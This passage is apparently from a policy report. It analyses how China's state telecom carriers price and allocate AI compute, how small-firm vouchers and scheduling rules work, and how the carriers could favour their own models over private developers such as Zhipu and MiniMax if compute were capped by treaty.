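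Even under market pricing, the Price Law forbids a seller from charging business customers different prices for the same service when their trading conditions are equal. In principle, this would protect an AI start-up if China Mobile charged it more than another customer for competing with China Mobile's own models. Proving such discrimination could be hard, because two clusters rarely have the same chips, network links and contract length.

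To regulate the price of compute, the NDRC would normally have to add it to the central catalogue, with the State Council's approval. Officials would then have to investigate costs and, if they treated compute as a public utility, hold a hearing. If leasing compute counted as a telecom service, the State Council would also have to amend the Telecommunications Regulations. China Telecom's marketing already compares its tokens to water, electricity and gas, but the comparison has no legal effect.

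Defining the product would be harder, because chips differ in speed and in how well they run developers' software. Officials would probably need a price list by chip type, which they would have to revise as new chips arrived.

A temporary control would be much quicker. When the price of an important good or service rises sharply, or seems likely to, the Price Law lets the State Council or a provincial government impose a ceiling, limit profit margins or make sellers declare increases in advance. A jump in lease prices after Beijing accepted a cap would fit that description well. (The NDRC and the market regulator published a draft revision of the law in 2025, so the details may change.)

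As the carriers' owner and political superior, the state can also push their prices down. In 2018, four years after telecom tariffs moved to market pricing, the government used its annual work report to call for mobile data prices to fall by at least 30% within the year, and the carriers cut them. Beijing could make a similar demand about compute without changing the pricing catalogue. It has less leverage over private sellers, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud, three of the five market leaders that CAICT names.

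### Scarcity and who would profit from it

If the number or total speed of machines were capped, high lease prices couldn't attract the new supply that normally pushes prices back towards cost. If developers wanted 20,000 cards and the cap allowed 10,000, the price would rise until enough developers gave up or made do with less. Economists call the resulting gap between price and cost a scarcity rent.

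H100 rental prices suggest how large the gap could be. At the peak of 180,000 yuan a month, a server with eight H100s rented for about 31 yuan per card-hour, compared with less than 13 yuan once the shortage eased. If the lower price is close to cost, the gap on a cluster of 10,000 cards is about 1.6 billion yuan a year. It may not be close, since owners with empty data centres sometimes lease below cost, and American export controls made H100s expensive to obtain. But the machine was the same at both prices, so much of the change must have come from supply and demand.

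China Mobile's reported capacity equals the rated speed of about 114,000 H100s. Charging the higher price for all of it would bring in about 18 billion yuan a year more than charging the lower price. Its intelligent computing services earned 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The 18 billion yuan estimate is generous, because some of the machines are rented and Chinese chips may be worth less to developers, but it gives an idea of what the carriers might gain from a cap.

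Who actually collected the money would depend on how the state assigned compute:

| How developers get compute | Who collects most of the scarcity rent |
|---|---|
| A carrier leases out its own machines at the market price | The carrier and its shareholders |
| A carrier schedules another owner's machines | The owner, unless the carrier can demand a larger commission |
| The state auctions capped shares | The state |
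| The state gives shares away and allows resale | The developers that receive them |
| The state holds lease prices near cost | The customers that get a lease |

In the first case, the state would get part of the money through its ownership. If China Mobile paid out all the extra profit as dividends, its state-owned parent would receive about 69% and outside shareholders the rest. An auction would send all the rent to the state, but it would favour developers with a lot of cash. Tencent could outbid a start-up even if the start-up had a better use for the machines.

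Under a cap on total operations, by contrast, developers might use up their shares while many machines stood idle. The right to compute would then be scarce even though chips were plentiful. Lease prices could fall, and a carrier with a large fleet but no say over the shares might earn less than it does now. If the treaty instead limited the production of new chips, as Scher and colleagues' draft would allow, chip makers could take some of the rent by raising their prices.

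Of the five arrangements, price control would give the carriers the most discretion and the least extra revenue. At a controlled price of 13 yuan per card-hour, many developers willing to pay 31 would want the same machines but could no longer get them sooner by paying more. Unless a ministry wrote rules for choosing between them, the carriers' staff would decide whom to serve. Some customers who got machines might then sublease them at a higher price, if their contracts allowed it.

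## Who is served first in small-firm programmes, vouchers and state projects

Chinese authorities run many programmes to make compute cheaper for small firms. No known published rule sets the order in which a carrier must serve customers when a cluster is full, or the priority a large private AI developer would get. The carriers may well have such rules in their contracts or internal manuals.

A subsidy lowers a customer's bill but does not by itself give the customer earlier access to machines. A reserved quota sets machines aside for a particular group, and queue order determines whose job starts next on machines that several customers share.

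| Form of help | What it does when every machine is taken | Nearest Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Nothing, unless the seller lets price decide | City compute vouchers |
| Reserved quota | Lets the favoured group keep working, up to the quota | Small-firm compute pools, which MIIT encourages |
| Place in the queue | Gives the customer the next free machine | No published rule known |

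### The small-firm campaign

In April 2026, MIIT's general office issued notice No. 14, launching a campaign to bring affordable compute to small and medium-sized firms. The ministry wants a low-cost service system that covers at least 10 of the 15 industry categories in China's size standards for firms by the end of 2028, as Cheng (2026) reported in *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs, aiming for low-cost computing access*. Most of the intended users are ordinary businesses that would use AI rather than develop it. MLex's *China unveils plan to expand low-cost computing for SMEs by 2028* (2026) adds that authorities will prioritise support for digital upgrades in certain sectors, but this does not give firms in those sectors priority for machine time.

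An AI developer can be officially classed as a small or medium firm and still need a lot of compute. Under China's 2011 size standards, a software firm falls in that class if it has fewer than 300 employees or less than 100 million yuan in annual revenue. Press reports in early 2025 put DeepSeek's staff at under 200, so it might have qualified on headcount alone.

According to GMT8 Press, MIIT's notice "guides" carriers and other compute companies to build small data centres near clusters of small firms, with machines that can both train and run models. It also "encourages" dedicated compute pools for small firms. The Manila Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026) reports similar guidance on building data-storage centres, and says MIIT encourages local authorities to offer vouchers and make them simpler to use.

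In Chinese policy documents, "guide" and "encourage" are weaker than "must". The published summaries of the notice include no capacity quota for each carrier, no maximum price and no penalty for inaction. A small firm therefore couldn't use the notice to demand compute from China Mobile. But the guidance probably influences the carriers more than it influences Alibaba Cloud, because the state chooses the carriers' top managers.

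The facilities MIIT has in mind would be of limited use to a large AI developer. A site with a few eight-card servers can run a finished model for nearby factories or adapt a small one, but it can't train a large model. A dedicated pool could take chips from large developers if it were big enough, so its size would matter a great deal under a cap, and MIIT is not known to have set one.

The campaign also includes two experiments, the "compute supermarket" and the "compute bank". The supermarket is a marketplace where small firms can choose among suppliers. According to Cheng, a company deposits idle capacity in the bank and withdraws it later. Pan Helin, who sits on an MIIT expert committee, described the bank differently to the Global Times, as quoted by The Manila Times. He said small firms get a quota to use now and pay for later, and suppliers can use their compute as security for loans.

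Idle chip time can't be stored, so a deposit can only be a promise of computing time later. Suppose a firm leaves 100 cards unused for eight hours a night over ten nights. The bank could let others use those 8,000 card-hours and owe the firm the same amount later. That works as long as depositors want their hours back at different times. In a shortage they might all want them at once, and the bank would need a rule for whom to serve first.

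ITHome's *探索“算力超市”和“算力银行”* (2026) reports that CAICT and an industry alliance started building a "compute supermarket" and a "compute bank" in July. The supermarket has had services to sell since September, when organisers of a national computing conference released the campaign's first service list. The list includes container rental (leasing an isolated slice of a server), whole servers and pay-per-token models. Yicai's *首批普惠算力赋能中小企业发展服务清单发布* (2026) says start-ups can use the services to train and test models. According to TMTPost, the three carriers took part in the launch alongside Alibaba Cloud, the AI company SenseTime and Infinigence, so a small firm can use the campaign's marketplace without buying from a carrier.

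MIIT has promised cheaper compute to several overlapping groups. A plan for AI start-ups, which Eastmoney reported in September, offers them low-cost capacity pooled through the China Computing Power Platform. In other documents, MIIT tells software firms, and companies that help others adopt AI, to use vouchers. A plan for small firms from ten departments continues the campaign to 2030. As reported, none of these documents gives one group priority over another.

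### How a compute voucher works

Vouchers are the most concrete benefit on offer. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists programmes in Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu, Shenzhen and Ningbo, and in the provinces of Henan and Shandong. The details differ, but a typical programme works roughly like this:

1. A local government sets a budget, a discount rate and usually a ceiling for each firm.
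2. A firm applies, in some places through a public service platform for small businesses. Officials check that it meets the conditions, which may include local registration, size and a suitable project.
3. The firm leases compute from a supplier that the programme accepts.
4. The supplier deducts the voucher from the bill, or the firm pays in full and claims the discount back.
5. Whoever is owed the money submits proof, such as the contract, invoice and usage record, and the government pays.

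Fujian's programme seems to pay the buyer. The province's *关于开展2026年省级人工智能项目申报工作的通知* (2026) invites organisations that operate there to apply for a subsidy on compute they buy. If a programme pays the supplier instead, the supplier has to wait for its money, and a large carrier can wait longer than a small data-centre company.

Shanghai has published enough detail to work out an example. OODA Loop's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports that the city set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers covering up to 80% of rental fees. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) gives a ceiling of 1 million yuan per eligible firm for vouchers covering compute, models and training text, as part of the city's support for "AI towns". The rate and the ceiling may not apply to the same firms, and it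 is unclear whether any carrier redeems these vouchers. The example assumes that both limits apply and China Telecom is an accepted supplier.

Suppose a Shanghai start-up leases 64 H100s for 30 days at the 2025 market price of 12.8 yuan per card-hour:

64 × 720 hours × 12.8 yuan ≈ 590,000 yuan

At the full discount, the start-up pays about 118,000 yuan and the city pays 472,000. China Telecom receives the same 590,000 yuan as it would from any other customer, so the voucher gives it no financial reason to serve the start-up ahead of others. It may even slightly prefer other customers if the city pays late.

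The ceiling reduces the percentage discount on larger projects. The city's contribution hits the limit of 1 million yuan when the bill reaches 1.25 million yuan, after about 64 days on the same machines. On a bill of 2.5 million yuan, the discount falls to 40%. For a developer leasing 10,000 cards for a month at about 94 million yuan, it is about 1%. These vouchers can pay for much of a small training project but make little difference to a large laboratory.

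A strict treaty would still cover that small project. At half their rated speed, the 64 chips would perform about 8×10^22 operations in the month, eight times the approval threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. Beijing couldn't safely exempt every voucher user from a cap by assuming that small firms run only small jobs.

The budgets are also small compared with the cities' compute. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, provides 50 million yuan a year in compute vouchers from a special fund of 128 million yuan for computing and AI (Lian 2026, *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*). At 12.8 yuan per card-hour, that would cover the full rent of about 450 H100s for a year. The city has 125,000 PFLOPS of compute, 96% of it for AI. If the AI share is measured in FP16, it equals the rated speed of about 121,000 H100s, and the vouchers would pay for less than 0.4% of it. If the vouchers covered only half the rent,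 they would subsidise twice as many card-hours, still under 1% of the city's AI compute.

A voucher programme has some of the parts a system of capped shares would need. Officials decide who is eligible, set a limit for each firm and check claims against a supplier's records. But the limit applies to public money, so a firm that uses up its voucher can keep leasing machines at full price, whereas a firm that used up a capped share would have to stop.

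### What suppliers agree to when they join a public platform

Shanghai's call for its first group of compute partners, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, carries out the small-firm campaign locally. Suppliers connect their machines, report on them and promise a stable service. In return, they get introductions to customers and recommendations, and those with good results may also get policy or financial support.

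Suppliers agree to serve users in Shanghai through the platform. This kind of local preference is fairly common, and Fujian's subsidy also goes to organisations operating in the province. A developer's location may therefore affect its chances of public support more than the quality of its research does. Under a national cap, this could cause trouble if a city's platform kept scarce machines for local firms while a ministry wanted them used by a laboratory elsewhere.

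Each applicant may join as a supplier, a user or a company that helps build the platform, but only in one of these roles. This gives some protection against conflicts of interest, because a carrier that joined as a supplier couldn't also help build the software that chooses between suppliers. The protection may be weak, since the notice applies the limit to each "unit" and a carrier's many subsidiaries might count as separate units.

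Experts or officials review the applicants' resources, technical ability and plans. The notice doesn't say which jobs should run first or whether a supplier must accept a job the platform sends. A supplier could presumably provide a "stable service" to its existing customers and still tell a new one that the cluster is full.

### Government bodies and state firms

In February 2026, SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told centrally owned state firms, which include the carriers' parent groups, to act as key providers of AI computing infrastructure and to help other sectors adopt AI. SASAC also called for more investment in compute, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). As reported, the instructions don't specify which users to supply first or how much compute to set aside.

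If China Southern Power Grid and another central state firm wanted the same China Mobile cluster, SASAC could still influence who is served first, because it supervises all three groups and could press for a settlement. A private laboratory competing for those machines has no equivalent body to turn to. This is an inference from who supervises whom, and no documented case is known.

Chongqing comes closest to stating a preference for government work. Its June 2026 plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, commits city departments to supporting the operation of the city's digital governance centres and providing fast, high-volume compute for common problems in running the city. For businesses, it promises more vouchers and proposes combining them with loans for buying compute. The plan doesn't reserve a specific number of machines for either group.

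Chongqing's targets suggest that it wants to spread compute widely. The city aims to increase the number of firms using compute from 2,000 in 2025 to 10,000 in 2027, and the AI compute available for scheduling from 30,000 to 100,000 PFLOPS. The average per firm would fall from 15 PFLOPS to 10. Officials judged on these numbers would have more reason to help a thousand small users than one big developer.

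At a Chongqing event in 2025, China Telecom said its AI products would focus on government, education and healthcare, according to a promotional page in Chongqing Daily, *天翼云助推重庆数字经济发展迸发新活力* (2025). This is a sales strategy and doesn't show that the company keeps machines idle in case hospitals need them.

The best-known claim about state customers, which Sixth Tone attributed to industry insiders, is that they are the main buyers of token plans. Pan described the carriers' customers in much the same way, and attributed this to the carriers' strengths in computing power and security and to state firms' need to adopt AI. Neither he nor the insiders gave sales figures. The claim is plausible, but it dates from May, when the plans had only just gone on sale.

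The carriers court very small customers as well as large ones, and buying the most tokens doesn't get a customer served first. China Unicom's Shanghai branch offered one-person companies 30 million free tokens for testing, worth about 75 yuan at its normal rate, and half off their first plan.

A customer can also get priority by signing a lease before others do, and this may be the main factor in who is served first. If a ministry leases a whole cluster for a year, nobody else can use it during that time, even if no policy reserves it for the government. If China Telecom's 94% utilisation figure refers to leased machines, a newcomer usually has to wait for a contract to end or for new equipment.

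### What happens when a cluster is full

Customers with exclusive leases don't need to queue. The others either find that the product is sold out or submit jobs to a shared pool. Operators of shared clusters around the world use a few standard methods, often in combination:

- *First come, first served* starts jobs in the order they arrive.
- *Priority classes* put some jobs ahead of others, and may stop a running job to make room.
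- *Fair share* moves a customer down the queue if it has recently used a lot.
- *Backfilling* lets a small job go ahead if it can finish before a larger one needs the machines.

It isn't publicly known which of these rules the carriers use on their large clusters. The choice matters because a rule that looks neutral can work badly for AI developers. For example, on a full cluster of 1,000 cards, one developer might be waiting for 800 while many small firms want 50 each. If the scheduler gives cards to the next small firm whenever 50 become free, the cluster stays busy but the developer might never get its 800. To start the large job, the scheduler has to hold cards idle as they become free, or fill them only with jobs that will finish before the large job is due to start.

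Fair-share scheduling could be equally hard on a large laboratory. Training uses a lot of compute in a short period, so the laboratory would drop to the back of the queue after each run. A carrier could therefore disadvantage its biggest private customers without naming them in any rule.

Vouchers could affect who is served first if the carrier sold scarce machines to the highest bidder. Suppose one developer will pay up to 20 yuan per card-hour. A smaller firm will spend only 10 yuan of its own money, but it has a voucher that covers 80% of the price, so it can bid up to 50. It wins at just over 20 yuan, paying about 4 itself while the city pays about 16. If the city's share is capped at 1 million yuan, the voucher would cover about 62,500 card-hours, or 64 cards running for 41 days.

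Vouchers help a firm get served sooner only while few bidders have them. If every bidder had the same discount and the number of machines were fixed, they would bid up the price and be served in the same order as before. Most of the public money would then go to the owners of the machines. If the number of machines is capped, a city that wants to protect small firms would do better to reserve cards for them.

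MIIT's interconnection nodes are meant to share scheduling rules, so they could eventually provide a common order for serving users. But Shanghai's notice on the nodes, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知*, contains no ranking of users.

### Where large private developers stand

Large technology companies appear in these programmes mainly as suppliers. In June 2026, MIIT and six other bodies published a plan for cooperation between platform companies and smaller firms. TMTPost reports that the plan guides platform companies to connect their scattered compute and offer more affordable tokens. A company such as Alibaba would then be expected to provide cheap access, much as the carriers are.

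Carriers would still have reason not to serve large developers last, because these customers can pay the full price, sign long contracts and take a whole cluster at once. Small firms' subsidies are worth little when no machines are free.

Beijing might also change its preferences if compute were capped. The current programmes date from a period of rapid growth, when officials want more businesses to use AI and helping a small firm takes little from a large one. If the amount of compute were fixed and China were still trying to catch up with the United States, the government would have a strong reason to concentrate machines in a few of the best laboratories, whoever owned them.

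## Private AI developers as customers, partners and competitors of the carriers

How vulnerable a private laboratory is to the carriers depends partly on where it gets its compute now. The best public evidence comes from Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to describe their suppliers to investors. Neither is known to rely heavily on a carrier. MiniMax's largest known supplier is Alibaba Cloud, but most other suppliers in the two companies' filings are unnamed.

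### What Zhipu and MiniMax disclose

MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's review of its prospectus, *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. In its draft listing document, MiniMax reports spending 4.6 times its revenue, or about $141 million, on cloud services for training in 2024. It spent about the same amount in the first nine months of 2025, plus roughly $40 million on running finished models for customers.

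About a third of that nine-month total went to Alibaba Cloud, which sold MiniMax $58.4 million of services, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. Alibaba is named because it is also a large shareholder, and Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to disclose such dealings. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) caps its purchases from Alibaba Cloud at $115 million for 2026, $125 million for 2027 and $135 million for 2028. These caps don't guarantee MiniMax any machines. At the 2025 price of 12.8 yuan per card-hour, $115 million would rent about 7,000 H100s for a year.

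MiniMax identifies its main suppliers only by letter. ChinaTalk counts five Chinese suppliers, two based in Singapore and one incorporated in both countries. A carrier could be among the Chinese suppliers, but ChinaTalk doesn't identify one.

Zhipu has spread its purchases more widely. Its largest supplier accounted for 13.4% of them in the first half of 2025, down from 33.1% in 2022, and its five largest for about half. All five were unnamed Chinese cloud providers. The three carriers could have supplied at most about 40% of Zhipu's purchases, and only if each sold it as much as the largest supplier did. Their share was probably much lower, because reaching 40% would leave only two of the top five places for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

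This limit applies only to direct purchases. A cloud company could rent machines from China Telecom and resell the computing time to Zhipu, or keep its own machines in a carrier's building. In either case, Zhipu would depend on a carrier it has no contract with.

A small supplier can also be hard to replace when compute is scarce. Zhipu and MiniMax both raised the prices of their model services in 2026 because of strong demand and limited computing capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Zhipu has told investors that it expects no major technical obstacle to switching compute providers. Even if that is correct, it would still need to find a provider with spare capacity.

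### DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and iFlytek

The other leading developers disclose less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the hedge fund behind it, High-Flyer, had been building its own clusters for years. How much compute DeepSeek now rents, and from whom, isn't public.

The carriers' best-known link with DeepSeek is as users of its models. All three began offering them within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone run it commercially for free, so the carriers didn't need a revenue-sharing deal.

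Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had invested about $800 million in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, for a stake of roughly 36%. StepFun's investors include Tencent and Shanghai state funds. No known public contract shows how much compute either company buys from a carrier.

The clearest case of a carrier owning part of a developer is China Mobile's stake of about 10% in iFlytek, a speech and language company that ChinaTalk describes as partly state-owned. China Mobile has long been iFlytek's largest single shareholder. The stake doesn't mean iFlytek relies on China Mobile for compute, because iFlytek has a large training cluster that it built with Huawei.

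China Mobile would still have a financial reason to favour iFlytek over MiniMax. It would have a stronger reason to favour its own Jiutian models, because it would receive all of any extra profit they made but only about a tenth of any extra profit iFlytek made.

### Selling private models through a carrier

Zhipu's documented ties to the carriers are mainly through sales. ChinaTalk concludes from a description in Zhipu's prospectus that the company's second-largest customer in 2025 was almost certainly China Telecom's Ningxia branch. The branch paid at most about 21 million yuan in the first half of the year, since Zhipu's largest customer provided only 11% of its revenue in that period.

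Telecom companies provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from installing models on customers' own hardware, and other public-sector clients provided 29.4%. ChinaTalk says these figures cover nine months, but they seem to match Zhipu's accounts for six months. A carrier that also controlled Zhipu's compute could therefore pressure the company as both a supplier and a customer.

China Telecom also resells Zhipu's models. It reports that its marketplace, Xingchen TokenHub, offers 142 large models. Its "Tianyi token" plans include Zhipu's GLM5.3. Neither company has published how they divide the revenue, which would depend partly on who runs the model.

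On the cheapest plan, a customer pays 27.7 yuan for a million GLM5.3 output tokens. If Zhipu ran the model and China Telecom took a 20% commission, Zhipu would receive about 22 yuan and have to pay for the compute. If China Telecom ran the model and paid a 20% licence fee, Zhipu would receive about 5.5 yuan and pay nothing for compute. Under a cap that covered the use of finished models, the tokens would presumably count against Zhipu's share in the first case and China Telecom's in the second. A developer short of compute might then accept much less of the revenue to avoid using up its own share under the cap.

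### China Mobile's product with Tencent

China Mobile and Tencent launched a joint AI workspace for consumers and small businesses in May 2026. Cheng reported that customers can switch between models at a single token price. China Mobile's wider token service in Shanghai lets customers use several AI platforms through one account and pay on their phone bills. Tencent presumably wants access to China Mobile's billion mobile customers, and China Mobile gets a product it would otherwise have had to develop.

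The reported terms leave out the revenue split, whose machines run the models, and which company can see what customers do with the workspace. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether Tencent depends on China Mobile or uses it as just another sales channel. The second seems more likely because Tencent has a large cloud business of its own.

China Mobile has a separate system called MoMA that gives customers access to more than 300 models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Zhipu's GLM, alongside its own. MoMA chooses a model for each request. The company says this lowers the cost per token by more than 30% and computing resource use by more than 50%. It isn't clear whether the Tencent workspace uses MoMA.

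Tencent helps China Mobile sell AI services, but the two companies also compete in cloud computing. China Mobile reports that its public cloud revenue ranked among the top three in China for the first time, citing figures from the research firm IDC for the second half of 2025.

### Alibaba's chips in a China Unicom data centre

In September 2025, Chinese state television showed a China Unicom data centre in Xining, the capital of Qinghai province, with contracts for nearly 23,000 Chinese-made AI chips. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, had made 16,384 of them, and those chips had a combined capacity of 1,945 PFLOPS. If that figure is in FP16, their combined rated speed equals that of about 2,000 H100s.

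The broadcast showed that Alibaba's chips were going into a China Unicom building, but did not make clear who would own or use them. If Alibaba Cloud placed its own machines there, it is a tenant, and China Unicom controls the power, cooling and physical access. If China Unicom bought the chips, Alibaba is a supplier, and China Unicom decides who can lease them.

Under a cap on machines, the same chips could count toward different companies' shares depending on which of those two arrangements applied. Alibaba Cloud's joint centre with China Mobile in Hami also raises the question of whose share the chips would count toward, and its published description doesn't show how ownership is divided.

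### How a carrier could favour itself

China Mobile and China Telecom train their own models, sell competitors' models and lease machines to companies that develop models. China Mobile released Jiutian 4.1 in the first half of 2026. China Telecom says it has been developing a new generation of Xingchen models with "ultra-large parameter counts". These would presumably need the same kind of clusters that private laboratories want.

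The simplest way for China Mobile to hold back a rival such as MiniMax would be to say that a cluster was full while reserving the next free machines for Jiutian, China Mobile's own model. MiniMax would have trouble disproving the claim, because China Mobile already reports high utilisation. No such case is publicly documented. But the office that schedules China Mobile's machines answers to the same top management as the department that develops Jiutian, and no published rule prevents the office from putting Jiutian first.

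A carrier could also provide worse machines. In most large training runs, all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next, so a few slow servers can hold back thousands of others. A customer that leases whole servers can test for this and complain, but it would find it harder to object to an unfamiliar type of chip. China Telecom has trained Xingchen models on Chinese chips, so its engineers already know how to use them. A start-up whose software runs on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it, which would put the start-up at a disadvantage even if China Telecom treated everyone equally.

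Quality can suffer in token sales too, if the system that chooses a model favours the carrier's own. Suppose China Mobile charges 2.5 yuan per million tokens, compute costs 1.2 yuan for any model, and an outside developer charges a fee of 0.8 yuan. China Mobile would keep 0.5 yuan when it used the outside model and 1.3 yuan when it used its own model, Jiutian. A system designed only to cut costs would therefore tend to choose Jiutian, even if nobody intended to harm a rival. China Mobile hasn't published MoMA's selection rules or the share of requests that go to Jiutian.

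Another method is a margin squeeze, in which a carrier raises the price of compute for a developer while selling tokens from its own model cheaply. For example, a developer might pay 1.5 yuan in rent to produce a million tokens, which both it and the carrier sell for 2 yuan. If the carrier raised the rent by half, the developer's cost would rise to 2.25 yuan, and it would lose money unless it charged more than the carrier. There is little sign of this today, since the carriers' token plans are generally no cheaper than those of cloud companies. The Price Law's ban on discrimination between business customers might not prevent a squeeze, because the carrier could charge every outside developer the same high rent.

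The most immediate risk seems to be that carriers can learn about competitors from the compute those competitors lease. Leasing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. If a developer leased 8,000 H100s for six weeks, the carrier could estimate that it was training a model with about 1.4×10^25 operations, assuming the chips ran at half their rated speed. The carrier might then know the approximate size of a rival's next model months before its release. Token sales can also show which models are gaining customers and in which industries.

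The carriers routinely collect this information because they need it for billing. There is no public evidence that they have passed it to their model teams, but a private developer would have almost no way to find out if they did. No known published rule prohibits this sharing.

### Why the carriers might serve their rivals anyway

The carriers have good commercial reasons to lease machines to competitors. China Mobile's profit fell by 6.3% in the first half of 2026, and its revenue from communications fell by 5.7%. Intelligent computing services provided 46% of the growth in its computing revenue. Its AI services, a broad category that includes cultural content and e-commerce, grew by only 0.9%. If China Mobile turned away a large tenant to protect its Jiutian models, it would give up income from a fast-growing business to help one that may earn much less.

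The carriers' own models also seem to have had a small share of the market. No carrier was among the five largest sellers of language models in China in 2024, according to revenue figures from Zhipu's prospectus cited by ChinaTalk. iFlytek led with 9.4%, followed by Zhipu with 6.6% and Alibaba with 6.4%. The figures predate DeepSeek's rise and the carriers' token plans, so the ranking may have changed.

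A developer that one carrier turns away can try the other two, or a private company. Fang Lei, the chairman of DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that his company plans a cluster of 100,000 PFLOPS, which would be close to China Mobile's total reported capacity today. DataCanvas also charges customers only for the compute they use, so those with irregular demand don't have to lease whole machines. Fang said some small firms now spend about 2 million yuan a year, whereas a conventional lease would have started at tens of millions.

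The largest private firms need the carriers' machines least. Tencent's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 31.9 billion yuan, about 85% of what China Mobile plans to spend on computing in the whole year. Some of Tencent's money goes to things other than computing, but it spends enough that a carrier would find it hard to cut the company off from compute.

Private cloud companies have conflicts of interest too. Alibaba develops Qwen, sells compute to MiniMax, owns 17% of MiniMax's Class A shares and buys access to MiniMax's models. MiniMax can spend up to $115 million with Alibaba Cloud in 2026, while Alibaba can spend up to $650,000 on MiniMax's model services. MiniMax has kept releasing competitive models, so buying compute from a rival doesn't necessarily ruin a developer. Alibaba's stake may help, because it gives Alibaba a reason to want MiniMax to succeed. The carriers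 are not known to hold a comparable stake.

These arguments would be weaker under a tight cap. A carrier with more applicants than machines could refuse MiniMax and still lease every machine. Competition between the three carriers would also help less if all were full, and their common ultimate owner could tell them to follow the same order of priority. DataCanvas might not be allowed to build its cluster.

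### Which developers would be exposed

Developers' exposure to the carriers would depend heavily on how much compute the carriers controlled. If the carriers controlled only their own machines, most well-known developers could probably manage with private clouds or their own chips. But if every developer had to rent all compute through a carrier, MiniMax's contract with Alibaba Cloud would no longer protect it.

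| Developer | Compute from elsewhere | Known ties to carriers | Exposure if carriers controlled all rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent | Large fleets of their own | Alibaba's data-centre projects with two carriers; Tencent's product with China Mobile | Low, except for machines in carriers' buildings |
| DeepSeek | Its own chips, current number unknown | Carriers sell its models | Uncertain |
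| iFlytek | Cluster built with Huawei | China Mobile owns about 10% | Moderate, with a possible advantage over other developers |
| Zhipu | Several unnamed Chinese clouds | China Telecom buys and resells its models | High |
| MiniMax | Alibaba Cloud and other suppliers, some in Singapore | None confirmed | High |
| New start-up without chips or a large backer | Whatever it can rent | Varies | Very high |

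Moonshot and StepFun are missing from the table because too little is known about their compute. They probably rent most of it, which would make them about as exposed as MiniMax. Their investors could lobby for them, but Alibaba and Tencent would also seek larger shares for themselves.

A shortage of rented compute would hurt MiniMax sooner than Zhipu. About 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from models on customers' own hardware, so it could probably keep much of its business for a while even if it couldn't rent enough machines to train a successor. MiniMax runs its products on rented machines, but it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and already has suppliers in Singapore. It could move more of its work there, unless the cap also counted compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

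## How the carriers treated private firms that needed their networks

No carrier is known to have squeezed a private AI developer, but other firms have depended on the carriers for services they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Local internet providers needed long-distance capacity from China Telecom and China Unicom. From 2013, private firms bought mobile service wholesale from the carriers and resold it under their own brands. Both groups competed with their suppliers for customers, as an AI developer does when it leases chips from a carrier that has its own models.

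### The 2011 broadband inquiry

A local internet provider can lay cables to homes, but it needs a backbone, the long-distance network between cities, to carry traffic further. Mondaq's *Is China's AML Showing Its Teeth to the Large State-Owned Enterprises* describes two nationwide backbone operators in 2011. China Telecom dominated the south and China Unicom the north, so a provider in Guangzhou, in the south, had little choice of backbone.

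On 9 November 2011, NDRC official Li Qing said on state television that the commission was investigating both companies for using their dominance to hold back rivals. According to *Telecom firms to be investigated* (Chen and Tuo, 2011), this was the first such case against large state-owned enterprises.

Most reports put the two carriers' share of the internet access market at about two-thirds. Shanghai Daily's *Investigation into carriers still ongoing* later put their share of broadband at 90%. Meng (2012), in *The Application of China's Anti-Monopoly Law to State-Owned Enterprises in Special Industries*, explains that the lower figure was already enough for regulators to presume the carriers were dominant. Great Wall Broadband, another provider, depended on the two carriers for backbone capacity, which weakens some observers' objection that the carriers were not dominant because other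 providers also served the market.

The main allegation was price discrimination. Rival providers allegedly paid China Telecom three to a dozen times as much for access as other customers, such as companies that run websites. According to Shanghai Daily's *China's telecom giants face monopoly probe*, Li said rivals paid full price while customers who posed no threat got discounts. Meng cites press accounts of "black and white lists" that sorted customers into competitors and non-competitors. NDRC investigators collected evidence about China Unicom from five internet providers in Beijing, according to Marbridge Daily's *Rumor* (2011).

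Providers had avoided the high prices by buying capacity second-hand from website companies, which paid much less for it. Although this resale was legal, China Telecom told its provincial branches in August 2010 to stop it by refusing to deal with the resellers. Mondaq reports that this "sweep" affected thousands of internet users and was said to have triggered the inquiry.

The sweep also hit many state-owned providers, so belonging to the state didn't protect a company that competed with China Telecom.

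### How a margin squeeze works

Suppose a provider charges a household 100 yuan a month and spends 35 yuan on the local network and customer service. Its profit is the remaining 65 yuan minus what it pays for backbone capacity. The figures are invented, except that rivals' price for that capacity is three times the website companies' price, which is the low end of the allegation.

| Where the provider gets capacity | Cost of capacity (yuan) | Other costs (yuan) | Profit (yuan) |
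|---|---|---|---|
| From the carrier, at the website companies' price | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Second-hand from a website company | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| From the carrier, at the price for rivals | 75 | 35 | −10 |

Resold capacity keeps the provider in business and earns the website company 15 yuan. Once the carrier ends resale, the provider must pay 75 yuan and loses money on every household, however well it runs its local network.

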